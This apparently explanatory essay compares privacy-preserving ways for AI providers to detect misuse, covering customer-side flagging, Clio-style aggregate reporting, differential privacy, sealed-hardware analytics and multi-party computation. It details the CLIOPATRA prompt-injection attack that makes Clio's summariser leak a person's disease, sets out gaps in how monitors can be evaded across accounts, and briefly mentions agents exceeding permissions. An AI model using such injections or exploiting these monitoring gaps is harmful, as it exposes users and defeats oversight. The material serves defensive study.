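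| Keys | With customer-managed keys on, OpenAI cannot decrypt alone | Customer's, if the customer opts in |
| Who sees flags | Customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer; the September announcement does not specify what Anthropic sees |
| Who investigates | Customer; OpenAI sees only what the customer shares | Customer's staff, under fully automated review |
| Who can enforce | OpenAI against the account; customer against its own users | Customer against its own users; the announcement sets out no rules for action by Anthropic |

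### One flag in each system

Suppose the bank uses OpenAI's system when the thief starts work. On the first night, the thief's question about the error message is not flagged, and no record of it remains outside the bank's own logs. On the second night, the thief asks for a script that lists the machines on a network. A classifier refers the request for review, and the system encrypts it and writes it to the bank's storage. The automated reviewer labels it as apparent preparation for an intrusion. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity rating of medium, while the bank receives the full alert.

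The bank's security team can now check things that OpenAI could not. It finds that the credentials belong to an engineer on holiday and that nobody had approved a scan, so it cancels the credentials. But to find out what happened on the first night, the team needs its own records, because OpenAI's system stored records only from the second night. Gogia makes this point in CBINEWS, saying that the product detects abuse but is not a forensic record, and that OpenAI does not claim it is.

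If the scan had instead been an authorised test, the bank could have closed the alert internally. It would have needed to contact OpenAI only if OpenAI had restricted the account, and it could then have sent the test's approval form without sharing the conversation.

With Anthropic's system, both nights' requests would be in the bank's own storage if the bank keeps all its activity data. The monitor would compare them with each other and with the account's earlier traffic, and it might flag stolen credentials where OpenAI's reviewer had flagged one suspicious script. Pogorelec reported that the alert contains no prompts or responses, so the bank's staff would open their own logs to read what the thief had asked. They might cancel the credentials at the same time as in the first case, but they would start with a better idea of what had happened.

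In both versions the bank is the victim and wants to stop the thief. It also has a security team that reads its alerts.

### What a customer can check

A customer can test the guarantees that depend on how the systems store and encrypt data. It can look in its own storage account to see which records are there and when they expire, and it can withdraw a key to confirm that the monitor stops working. The large cloud companies' key services also log each use of a key, so the customer can count how often the provider's software decrypted its records. The log does not show what the software did with the text afterwards.

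The rest depends on contracts and trust. A model has to work on readable text unless it runs on sealed hardware, so OpenAI and Anthropic can in principle copy a prompt while answering it. Customers rely on the companies' word that they don't. Shiina and colleagues describe both companies' efforts to offer confidential inference as still under way.

Software can partly enforce the promise that only a category and a severity reach OpenAI, since a program can be written to produce output only in a fixed format. But the customer cannot see which program ran, and it does not control the list of categories, the sampling rate or the classifier's threshold. Changing any of these alters what the signal reveals or how many conversations the system stores. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and verification the hard part.

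OpenAI's white paper can help an expert judge the design. This was impossible in August because the technical details were not public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The white paper cannot prove that the software in use matches the design. Remote attestation could, but every update changes the program's fingerprint, and someone must then inspect the new version before customers can rely on it. Tetali names software updates as one of the open challenges. They are difficult because a company fighting new attacks wants to change its monitor quickly, often without showing the attackers how.

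### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending flags to the customer works when the customer wants to know about problems. This covers much of the harm, including stolen credentials and agents that keep going after someone tells them to stop. The main objection to both systems is that the people who can see the evidence may not act on it. A company may be planning fraud or a cyberattack, the employee who receives the alerts may be the one misusing the account, or an overworked security team may leave the alerts unread.

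One reply is that the provider can still block requests without the customer's permission, using filters that act while a model is answering. Anthropic states that none of the new controls change how its models behave, so Fable's safeguards should keep refusing dangerous requests even from a customer that ignores every flag. This limits the damage from requests that are dangerous individually. It does little about harmless-looking requests that together form an attack, which are the reason both companies wanted to look across conversations.

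OpenAI can also act on the signal alone, though this works better for small customers than for large ones. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a front company with 200 conversations a month would produce a false flag about once every five months, so ten flags in a week would stand out. A large bank with 100,000 conversations a month would produce about 100 false flags a month, and that total would vary by ten or so by chance, so five more flags from a dishonest employee would go unnoticed. The severity level helps if serious flags are rare, but it cannot distinguish a criminal from a security team that studies real malware.

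OpenAI could restrict the account and see whether the customer appeals. An innocent customer can often clear itself by sharing the conversation, so silence is some evidence of guilt. This evidence is weakest for the customers who most need these systems. A law firm that cannot show a privileged document to outsiders would also have to stay silent, and it could lose its access despite being innocent.

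If OpenAI suspects the customer itself, it can impose Safety Retention and have its staff read what the classifiers flag. This is probably the strongest answer to the objection, because it restores human investigation only where there is a specific reason for it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, and a guilty customer would be unlikely to continue as before. Any earlier evidence is in storage that the customer controls, so the customer could delete it or withdraw the key. OpenAI would presumably see from its index that records were missing, and might be justified in closing the account for breaking a storage rule, but it would not find out what the records contained.

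Anthropic's announcement gives a less complete answer. Flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there", but it doesn't explain what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic does keep the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention, so it may know more than the announcement implies. It could also require customers to confirm by a deadline that they have dealt with a serious flag, without asking to see the conversation. Neither company mentions such a rule in its announcement. The rule would be an easy way to address neglected flags, but it wouldn't stop customers from lying about having dealt with them.

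Both companies also vet customers to keep wrongdoers out. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which gives OpenAI a contractual claim when users break them. Vetting should work reasonably well against a criminal's newly registered shell company, but it works poorly against a dishonest employee of a respectable bank. Large firms, however, already monitor their staff for insider threats and can send the AI alerts to a team that doesn't use the account. A criminal who expects to fail vetting can use a consumer account instead. These systems don't cover consumer accounts, but the provider can still store their conversations.

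These systems also limit what a provider can learn about attacks, even when every customer is honest. A provider's investigators study what attackers did and use that knowledge to improve the classifiers, but under these systems they learn mainly from customers who choose to share. OpenAI would learn from appeals about false flags that annoyed someone enough to complain, but attacks that the monitor missed would generate no appeals. Gogia observes that zero data retention moves the forensic burden to the customer without removing it.

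Splitting the evidence by customer also helps an attacker who uses several victims at once. Someone with stolen keys from five companies could do a fifth of the work through each. Under the June rule, Anthropic's investigators could have compared the five sets of flagged conversations. When customers hold the records, each can investigate only its own fifth, and OpenAI would see at most five short signals. Even if those signals fell in the same category and on the same night, they might equally have come from five unrelated engineers. A monitor with permission to read all five customers' records could make the connection, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its monitor compares conversations across customers.

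## The case for reporting only aggregate patterns

A monitor that works inside one customer's account cannot link the parts of an attack spread across five accounts. A provider could link them by studying all its traffic together, and supporters of aggregate reporting think it can do so without disclosing anything about a single user. They point out that regulators and insurers mostly need rates. A regulator worried about election fraud has little use for the conversations, and would have to protect them if it had them. Supporters therefore think the provider should release only patterns that many users share.

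Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published three weeks before the elections, reports aggregate figures from 250,000 conversations in a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. An election authority can use these figures to set priorities, and they identify nobody. But if the 0.002% figure refers to the whole sample, it is based on about five conversations.

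Aggregates could also make outsiders less dependent on what the companies choose to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real-world use, and that their publications often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. A regulator could work the same way, although it would have to trust the company to run its query properly.

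### How Clio turns conversations into patterns

Anthropic did both analyses with a system now called Anthropic Insights, which runs in stages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system under its original name, Clio.

First, a small language model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as the task the user wanted done. For a long exchange about a shop's website, that facet might be "write search-engine keywords for garden furniture". An ordinary program adds simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

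Clio then converts each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The standard k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each cluster and writes a title and short summary for it. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

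Clio has four privacy protections. The first model has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or separate accounts. The model that writes the summaries has similar instructions, and a final model, the auditor, scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5 and removes those that score 1 or 2. Tamkin and colleagues accept that any one protection can fail and rely on the combination.

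Researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio's clusters matched the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly, they think, because the model that generated the conversations wrote evasively about those subjects. Both figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations into broad topics, which is easier than telling a criminal's question from a student's. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final summaries contained private information.

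### What Clio found, and with which protections off

Clio has helped catch abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but investigators found a coordinated spam network and banned it. Other clusters helped them find accounts that used an identical elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play, and people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections, to look for misuse it had not anticipated.

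These results support cross-session detection, but not aggregate-only reporting. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. They need to do this because Anthropic can't ban anyone without identifying the account. Investigators used the aggregate view to decide where to look, and then read conversations.

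The case for reporting only aggregate patterns is stronger when the aim is to correct safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning conversations were, then compared the average score in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their monsters' combat statistics. They also failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. To correct errors like these, an engineer needs to know the type of conversation but not who had it.

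Clio also has a gap in coverage where the 2026 dispute was fiercest. Its published results leave out business customers, and even its safety runs exclude trusted organisations with zero retention, so the bank with the stolen credentials would not appear in either.

### An attack on the layered protections

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) showed that an outsider could get a copy of Clio to reveal one person's medical history. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker can open accounts, send messages and read the published summaries, and knows which models Clio uses, its minimum cluster size and the list of 47 possible diseases.

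The attacker writes a message that mentions the known details, so it will probably land in the same cluster as the target's conversation. The message also contains prompt injections, text that a model mistakes for instructions. One makes the first model pass the message on without rewording it, and another makes the summarising model include the patient's disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker sends the message 49 times. Clio discards clusters below the minimum to protect small groups, so if a summary appears, the attacker knows that someone else's conversation has joined the 49 messages.

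The researchers mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, into 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. When Claude models ran the pipeline, a simple text search of the summaries identified the correct disease for 34% of targets, and a language model reading the same summaries did so for 39%. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone was correct for 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answers only when a matching summary names a disease, answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the same cautious attack on Alibaba's Qwen models, which filtered out much less.

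The attack succeeded less often as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, a Claude-based pipeline exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Every answer was correct at 100,000 too. A real analysis may sample from far more traffic, in which case most of the attacker's 49 copies would never enter the sample. The attacker can send more copies, but the summarising model receives only a sample of each cluster, and with 1,000 copies the target's conversation would have about a 5% chance of being included. Any particular user is therefore at low risk, but a 2% failure rate is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the summaries contain no private information, and the people affected would never find out.

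Across four families of models, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters, and the auditor passed every one. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, often on the grounds that age and gender are ordinary demographic facts. Removing duplicate messages would not have been enough either, because the attacker can reword each copy.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk from attacks of this type and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to the system. For the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic commissioned an independent audit, whose testers were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an outsider who plants conversations, and that publishing summaries from studies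 designed by outsiders gives such a person a motive and a way to read the result. Their argument is stronger, since an audit can only rule out the attacks its testers try. But they attacked their own copy of Clio, and nobody has shown the attack working on Anthropic's live system.

### A guarantee that does not rely on a model's discretion

Clio's protections work if several language models follow their instructions, and prompt injection is a way of stopping them. Differential privacy replaces the instructions with random noise. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set E of possible results,

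Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under this guarantee, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which many methods set to zero. With ε = 0.04 the factor is about 1.04, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the published result about whether your record was included. The factor is about 2.7 with ε = 1 and about 72 billion with ε = 25, which is too large for the guarantee to offer any practical protection.

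The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number z drawn with probability density

(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the count, and b is the scale of the noise, which has a standard deviation of √2 × b. Suppose the true count is 100 with your record and 99 without it, and the published figure is 103. The noise would then be 3 with your record and 4 without it. The likelihoods of those two values differ by a factor of e^(1/b), which equals e^ε because Δ is 1. The same holds for any other published figure, whatever else the reader knows about you.

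Under differential privacy, privacy losses add up, so two reports on the same records at ε = 1 have a total privacy loss of ε = 2. Later use of a published result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so a language model can safely write the report if it receives only the noisy numbers.

### Urania

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use both facts to build a differentially private version of Clio. Like Clio, their system summarises and embeds each conversation, but it finds the cluster centres with a noisy form of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most frequent keywords and gives only those to the model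 that writes the cluster's summary.

The summarising model never reads a conversation, so it cannot follow an instruction planted in one. With one message, an attacker can at most shift a cluster centre slightly, add one to a cluster's size and vote for five keywords. The total ε is the sum of the ε values used for the centres, sizes and keywords.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania at very weak privacy settings. With Claude models, the share of the cautious attacker's answers that were right fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. The formal guarantee is nearly worthless at those values, but the noise put unrelated diseases into the summaries, and the attacker could no longer tell which were real. With Qwen models at ε = 50, all the answers were still right. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so the test was not independent, though the result is what one would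 expect from the mathematics.

The noise that protects privacy in Urania also removes detail. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private Clio also appeared in Urania's output. With the noise switched off, Urania covered 91%. At the weakest privacy setting, with a total ε of about 17 including the keyword list, it covered 72%. At the strongest, with an ε of about 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters had fallen from roughly 3,700 to 300. A language model asked to compare individual summaries chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were more focused. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain types of conversation, but they could not determine which. Such gaps are especially serious for a safety regulator, because new forms of misuse start out as small topics.

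More data makes up for much of this, because the noise stays the same size however many records there are. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, a far stronger guarantee than any in the original tests. At that ε, a single Laplace count has a standard deviation of about 35, which hardly matters in a cluster of 2,500 conversations. The study could rank artists by how often users named them, and report that nearly 80% of the conversations about viral trends asked for people in the picture. The noise was still too great to compare the wording of prompts precisely, and the researchers dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

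Both studies protect individual conversations rather than people. If someone has ten conversations in the data, the ε for that person is ten times larger, which means a weaker guarantee. An ε of 0.04 becomes 0.4, which is still strong, but an ε of 5 becomes 50, a level at which Annamalai and colleagues' attack often worked. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem.

### PrivCert

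A report that protects users' privacy can still be wrong. If a summary states that users often discuss the side effects of medicines, the reader cannot tell whether the statement is based on thousands of conversations or comes from noise or the language model's own assumptions. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026) call this the evidence gap in *PrivCert* and try to close it by testing each statement before releasing it.

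The main method first generates candidate statements without looking at the data, for instance by filling a template with topics from a public list. Since this step uses no private records, it doesn't reduce privacy. For each candidate, a fixed model checks which conversations support it, and the system calculates the share that do. The system then adds Laplace noise to that share and subtracts a safety margin. It publishes the statement with this cautious estimate only if the estimate is above a threshold, such as 5% of conversations. The margin is large enough that a statement without sufficient support is published at most, say, 5% of the time.

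On the same public chat dataset that Annamalai and colleagues used, the system released 27% of 200 candidate statements at ε = 20 but only 5% at ε = 1. The paper's bounds imply that about 30% had enough support, so the stricter setting withheld most of the supported statements. Nearly 30% of the statements released at ε = 1 were unsupported. This is consistent with the 5% guarantee, which applies to each candidate separately, because errors make up a large share of the output when a system tests many false statements and can confirm few true ones. At ε = 10, 1.4% of the released statements were unsupported, whereas other private text generators produced unsupported claims 62% to 73% of the time.

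The number of questions drives the cost. If m statements about n conversations share the budget equally, and β is the permitted error rate, the margin is

m × ln(1/2β) / (n × ε)

A true statement is reliably published only when its support exceeds the threshold by twice this amount. With ε = 1 and β = 5%, that margin is about five conversations for a single statement and about 920 for each statement in a list of 200. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that, in the worst case, any method with this kind of guarantee needs a margin that grows in proportion to the number of statements, so a regulator would do better to ask about ten statements than 200.

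It would also have to know what to ask, because PrivCert can only confirm statements that someone has proposed. Clio's main attraction was that it could find misuse nobody had thought of. A partial remedy is to release a private table once and answer later questions from it, as *SHIP* (2026) does. These questions use no more of the budget, but the table has to contain the relevant columns from the start.

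### Noise added inside sealed hardware

Urania and PrivCert protect users from a report's readers but not from the provider's own staff. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that protects users from both by adding the noise inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), shielded processors that hide data from the machine's owner.

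A user's device encrypts each record and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the values of ε and δ they must apply. A key service running in a TEE releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs. A small language model sorts each record into a category, and another program counts the categories and adds noise. Google's analysts receive only the noisy counts. The key service tracks how often each record has been used and stores this in the same database as the keys, so an operator who tried to reset the privacy budget would destroy the keys needed to read the data. Google publishes the programs' source code and a log of approved versions, which outsiders can check. The system is in production, and one published result shows what kinds of recordings people transcribe with Google's Recorder app.

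When a monitor releases a signal about each case, someone must inspect every update before customers can trust it. Reporting only aggregate patterns eases this problem. Under Google's policy, analysts can freely change the question the language model answers, because even a question designed to single out one person would yield only a noisy count. A provider could therefore start counting a new type of attack on the day it learned of it.

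The lengths of encrypted records and the timing of programs can still leak information, and Cheu and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. The system protects each upload separately, so people who upload often have weaker protection. Outsiders also cannot verify that Google deletes the uploads on time.

### What frequent reports cost

Suppose a regulator receives a daily count of the users whom a provider's monitor flagged, with ε = 1. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true count is 240, the regulator will usually see a number between 238 and 242.

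The regulator then asks for hourly counts to notice a surge sooner. The same user could be flagged every hour and appear in all 24 counts, so to keep the day's total at ε = 1, the provider gives each hour 1/24 of the budget. The noise in each count now has a scale of 24 and a standard deviation of about 34, while the true hourly figure is around ten. The regulator would see negative numbers in many hours, and a doubling from ten to twenty would be hard to tell from noise.

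Privacy loss also adds up across daily reports. A user whom the monitor flags every day for a month appears in 30 reports, so if each report has an ε of 1, the combined ε for that person is 30. An ε of 1 therefore means little unless the provider also states the period it covers.

Limiting how many hours a day any user can count towards reduces the noise. With a limit of three, the scale falls from 24 to 3 and the standard deviation to about 4. Cheu and colleagues' system uses limits of this kind and can choose them automatically. But a limit undercounts the most persistent users, who are of most interest in a count of misuse.

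Continual-counting methods help when the regulator wants a running total, such as the number of different users flagged so far. If the provider recalculates the total every hour, someone flagged at one in the morning appears in every later figure, and the privacy budget has to cover all of them. The provider can instead count each user only in the hour of their first flag, so that each person affects one hourly count and every count can use the full ε = 1. When the provider adds up the noisy hourly counts, the errors partly cancel. After 24 hours, the total has a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 34 if it is recalculated every hour.

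Even those small errors add up over longer periods, so a tree of counts works better. The provider adds noise once to the count for each hour, each pair of hours, each block of four, and so on. It can build any running total from a few of these blocks. The total for 13 hours, for example, is a block of eight, a block of four and a single hour. Each user falls into only one block of each size, so the provider splits the privacy budget among a handful of sizes instead of thousands of reports.

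| Running total, updated hourly, total ε = 1 | Recalculated each time | Sum of hourly counts | Tree of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (24 reports) | 34 | up to 7 | up to 14 |
| One year (8,760 reports) | about 12,400 | up to 132 | up to 71 |

The figures are standard deviations, in users. The tree is less accurate than simple addition for a single day, but it roughly halves the largest error over a year. Neither method helps with repeat flags, since both depend on counting each person once, and both work for numbers but not for written summaries. According to Liu and colleagues, how to update Urania's clusters as new conversations arrive is an open problem. A regulator could therefore follow a known harm almost hour by hour but would learn about new harms only from periodic studies.

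### What a pattern cannot show

If the data included the bank's conversations at all, the thief's would probably be grouped with those of thousands of honest engineers in a cluster about network administration. They would make the cluster slightly larger, but nothing about it would point to the bank. Even if an hourly count jumped by 200, the provider would still have to work out which accounts to suspend before it could stop an attack under way.

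Aggregate reporting is least suited to rare events. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns across many conversations. The noise added to protect privacy makes this worse when a report covers many subjects. At ε = 1, a count of five users in a single category is fairly easy to distinguish from noise, but in a report with 1,000 empty categories, about three would show five or more users by chance. The provider therefore has to suppress small counts or send the regulator looking for users who don't exist. One person trying to make a biological weapon would fall below any sensible cut-off, so a regulator that wants to know about that person needs the provider to report the incident itself.

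## The case for letting outsiders compute on data they cannot see

A provider that publishes aggregate patterns usually decides what to count. A regulator may have a different question, and the records needed to answer it may be spread across companies that don't trust one another. Supporters of joint computation think the records can stay where they are, whether one company holds them or several do. The regulator and the owners of the records agree on a question, a program computes the answer from records the regulator never sees, and only the answer is released. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) conclude that these tools are now mature enough that AI companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons for turning outside researchers away.

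If one company holds all the records, it can run the outsider's program on its own servers and send back the result. If several companies each hold a part, they can use secure multi-party computation (MPC).

### Adding up three secret numbers

Suppose an insurer wants to know how often AI agents exceeded their permissions last quarter at three competing firms. Firm A counted 12 incidents, firm B 7 and firm C 30, and none will share its count with the others or the insurer. They can still find the total by additive secret sharing, in which each firm splits its count into random pieces that add up to it.

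The firms agree to keep only the last two digits of any sum, so that 212 counts as 12. This works as long as the true total is below 100. Firm A picks two pieces at random between 0 and 99, say 45 and 81. Its third piece must be 86, because 45 + 81 + 86 = 212, which counts as 12. It keeps the 45, sends the 81 to B and sends the 86 to C. B and C split their own numbers the same way.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
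|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 45 | 81 | 86 | 212 | 12 |
| B's number | 63 | 20 | 24 | 107 | 07 |
| C's number | 58 | 9 | 63 | 130 | 30 |
| Each firm announces | 66 | 10 | 73 | 149 | 49 |

Each firm adds up the pieces in its column and announces the last two digits. Anyone can then add the three announced numbers to get 149 and keep the last two digits, 49.

B has seen one piece of A's number, the 81. A would have been just as likely to send 81 if its count had been 3 or 60, so B learns nothing about the count from it. The announcements don't reveal A's count either, because each one mixes pieces from all three firms. B can subtract its own 7 from 49 and learn that A and C had 42 incidents between them, but it could do that with any method that reveals the total. With only two firms, the same subtraction would expose the other firm's number, so a secret sum needs at least three.

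Sums can answer many kinds of questions. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, use a close variant of this method and show that two rounds of it can measure concentration. In the second round, each firm enters the square of its share of the total. A's share is 12/49, so it enters about 0.06. The three squares add up to 0.46, compared with 0.33 if every firm had the same number of incidents, so the insurer learns that the incidents are unevenly spread.

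Together, though, the two answers reveal much more than either does alone. Firm A knows that B and C had 37 incidents between them, and the only pair of numbers that adds up to 37 and produces an index of 0.46 is 7 and 30. A can't tell which firm had which number, but in a small industry it could probably guess. MPC protects only the inputs, so the firms have to consider their questions together or add noise to the results.

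### When firms collude, lie or drop out

If B and C share their numbers with each other, they can subtract 7 and 30 from 49 and learn A's number. No protocol can prevent this, since they need only the total and their own inputs. Larger groups are safer. Among 25 firms, 24 would have to work together to learn the last one's number, and a smaller group of colluders would learn only the combined total of the rest.

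False numbers are harder to deal with. If C enters 3 instead of 30, the total comes out as 22 and the others can't tell. C knows that 27 incidents are missing, so it alone has the right figure. C could also enter its true number, wait until A and B have announced their sums, work out the total and then announce a wrong sum. Stronger cryptographic protocols catch this second kind of cheating, but they don't catch a firm that enters a false count. Catching that would take some proof that the count came from authentic records.

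Abbe and colleagues accept that the method cannot guarantee truthful inputs. They would rely on measures that regulators already use against false reports, such as random inspections and criminal penalties. They also argue that a bank has little reason to lie if it knows nobody will see its figure. This argument is persuasive for a bank that fears embarrassment, but less so when a regulator acts on the total. If a high count of AI incidents would bring stricter rules for the whole industry, the firm with 30 incidents has the most to gain from reporting 3, and the lie would be harder to trace because each firm's figure is secret.

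A firm that goes offline also causes trouble, because without C's sum, for example, the other two are useless. Shamir's secret sharing avoids this. It hides each number as the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and gives every firm one point on the line. Any two points are enough to work out the line and therefore the number, but a single point reveals nothing about it. Two firms can therefore finish the calculation if the third disappears, but they could also work together to recover the third firm's number. A group that wants hourly totals has to decide how many absences to tolerate, and each additional absence it allows for reduces the number of firms that must collude to break the secrecy.

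### Checking hiring software for bias

MPC is well suited to checking for unfair outcomes, because different parties should hold the two kinds of data the check needs. An employer knows which applicants its software ranked highly and which it hired, but applicants have good reason not to tell the employer their ethnicity. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this with data-protection lawyers and staff of InfoJobs, a Spanish job site.

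The law shaped much of the design. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to keep monitoring them after release. It lets providers use sensitive data to look for bias in training and test data, but He and colleagues find no similar permission to check the results of a system in use. They think the same gap would remain under the amendments in the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal. That leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The only exception they consider relevant is explicit and freely given consent. Since an applicant may feel unable to refuse a prospective employer, their design has a trusted third party, such as a research centre or non-profit organisation, ask for consent instead.

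In their protocol, the model's provider sets up the monitoring system, and the deployer, usually the employer, holds the applications, rankings and hiring decisions. The recruitment site sends each applicant to a page run by the third party, with a pseudonymous reference number. The applicant can state their ethnicity there or decline. The third party turns the answer into a code, for instance 2, or −1 if the applicant declined. It then picks a random number, say 57, sends the deployer 59 and keeps −57. The two shares add up to 2, but neither reveals the code on its own. The third party deletes the original answer. The deployer receives a random-looking number for every applicant, so it can't tell who declined.

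When a check is due, the deployer and the third party run a joint computation on their shares. For each applicant, it tests whether the two shares add up to the code for a particular group. The result is a 1 or a 0 that stays hidden from both sides. The computation multiplies it by the applicant's outcome, 1 for shortlisted and 0 for rejected, and adds up the products. Dividing by the number of applicants in the group gives

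selection rate of group g = shortlisted applicants in g / all applicants in g

Another hidden test excludes everyone who declined. The calculation outputs only the rates, and a large difference between two groups is a reason to investigate. It can also be limited to qualified applicants, or weighted by how much attention recruiters pay to each position in the ranking.

These guarantees assume that both organisations follow the protocol and never pool their shares. The cryptography also doesn't protect answers from the third party, which sees each one in readable form before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to delete the original. Splitting the answer in the applicant's own browser would remove that need. He and colleagues are also inconsistent about when the request comes. Their legal argument depends on asking after the hiring decision, when refusing can no longer hurt the applicant,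 but the protocol they describe redirects applicants once they have submitted their applications. A companion paper, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), places the request after the hiring process is complete.

### What the hiring test showed

InfoJobs ran the system on data from January to June 2024, covering 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people to 8,429 job offers. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. In a separate test on artificial data, the results matched an unencrypted calculation to about eight decimal places. The company's dashboard could show, for example, that women made up 39.39% of the applicants for one job, compared with 35.09% for similar jobs and 43.30% across the site.

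This is good evidence that MPC is fast enough for a large employer to check its hiring every day, but much weaker evidence that the privacy arrangement works. InfoJobs simulated the third party itself, so one company held both sets of shares. It also used only age and gender, which users had already chosen to put on the site and which the GDPR doesn't treat as specially protected. The test therefore didn't show whether rejected applicants would tell a third party their ethnicity or religion.

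Whether applicants will do so affects accuracy as well as privacy. If members of a minority are less willing to answer, the rates describe only those who did, and no statistical method can fully correct for this without assumptions about those who didn't. The rates are also less certain for small groups. If 50 applicants from a group answer and 10 of them make the shortlist, the standard formula that He and colleagues give puts the true rate between about 9% and 31%. For 5,000 applicants with the same 20% rate, the range is about 19% to 21%. A single job offer will rarely attract enough applicants from a small minority to give an informative rate.

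InfoJobs also struggled to decide what should trigger an alert. US practice includes a rule of thumb that compares a group's selection rate with 80% of another's. EU law has no fixed threshold, and a court may accept a disparity that the employer can justify, so the company couldn't use the dashboard as an automatic alarm. It was also hard to measure fairness among qualified applicants. Nobody could assess hundreds of thousands of people by hand, so the system would have to rely on an algorithm's matching scores, which may contain the bias the system is meant to detect. A data scientist took about five months to build the demonstration, and spent most of that time joining the company's databases and designing the dashboard. He and his colleagues found that the hardest part was getting developers, sales staff and clients to interpret the figures correctly.

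### Two pilots with OpenMined's tools

OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software that lets outsiders analyse a single company's data. Its main program, PySyft, runs on the company's servers. A researcher writes analysis code, tests it on mock data with the same structure as the real records, and submits it with an explanation. The company reads the code and decides whether to run it. If it agrees, the researcher receives the result without seeing the records.

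The first pilot came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and online companies formed after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. Its members wanted independent researchers to study whether recommendation algorithms promote extremist material. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four outside researchers sent queries to the video site Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Each company set a privacy budget for its data, and PySyft enforced it by adding noise to the results. The project began in September 2022, and its first phase, which included building the software, ended in November 2023.

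Researchers tested whether Dailymotion's algorithm gave extra exposure to videos with high scores for suggestive content. Dailymotion approved their proposal and ran their code, and the researchers found no disproportionate amplification. Beers and Toner report that the arrangement spared both sides an extensive legal review. But this question was easier for a company to approve than one about terrorist recruitment would have been, and the researchers had to assume that the log Dailymotion loaded was complete.

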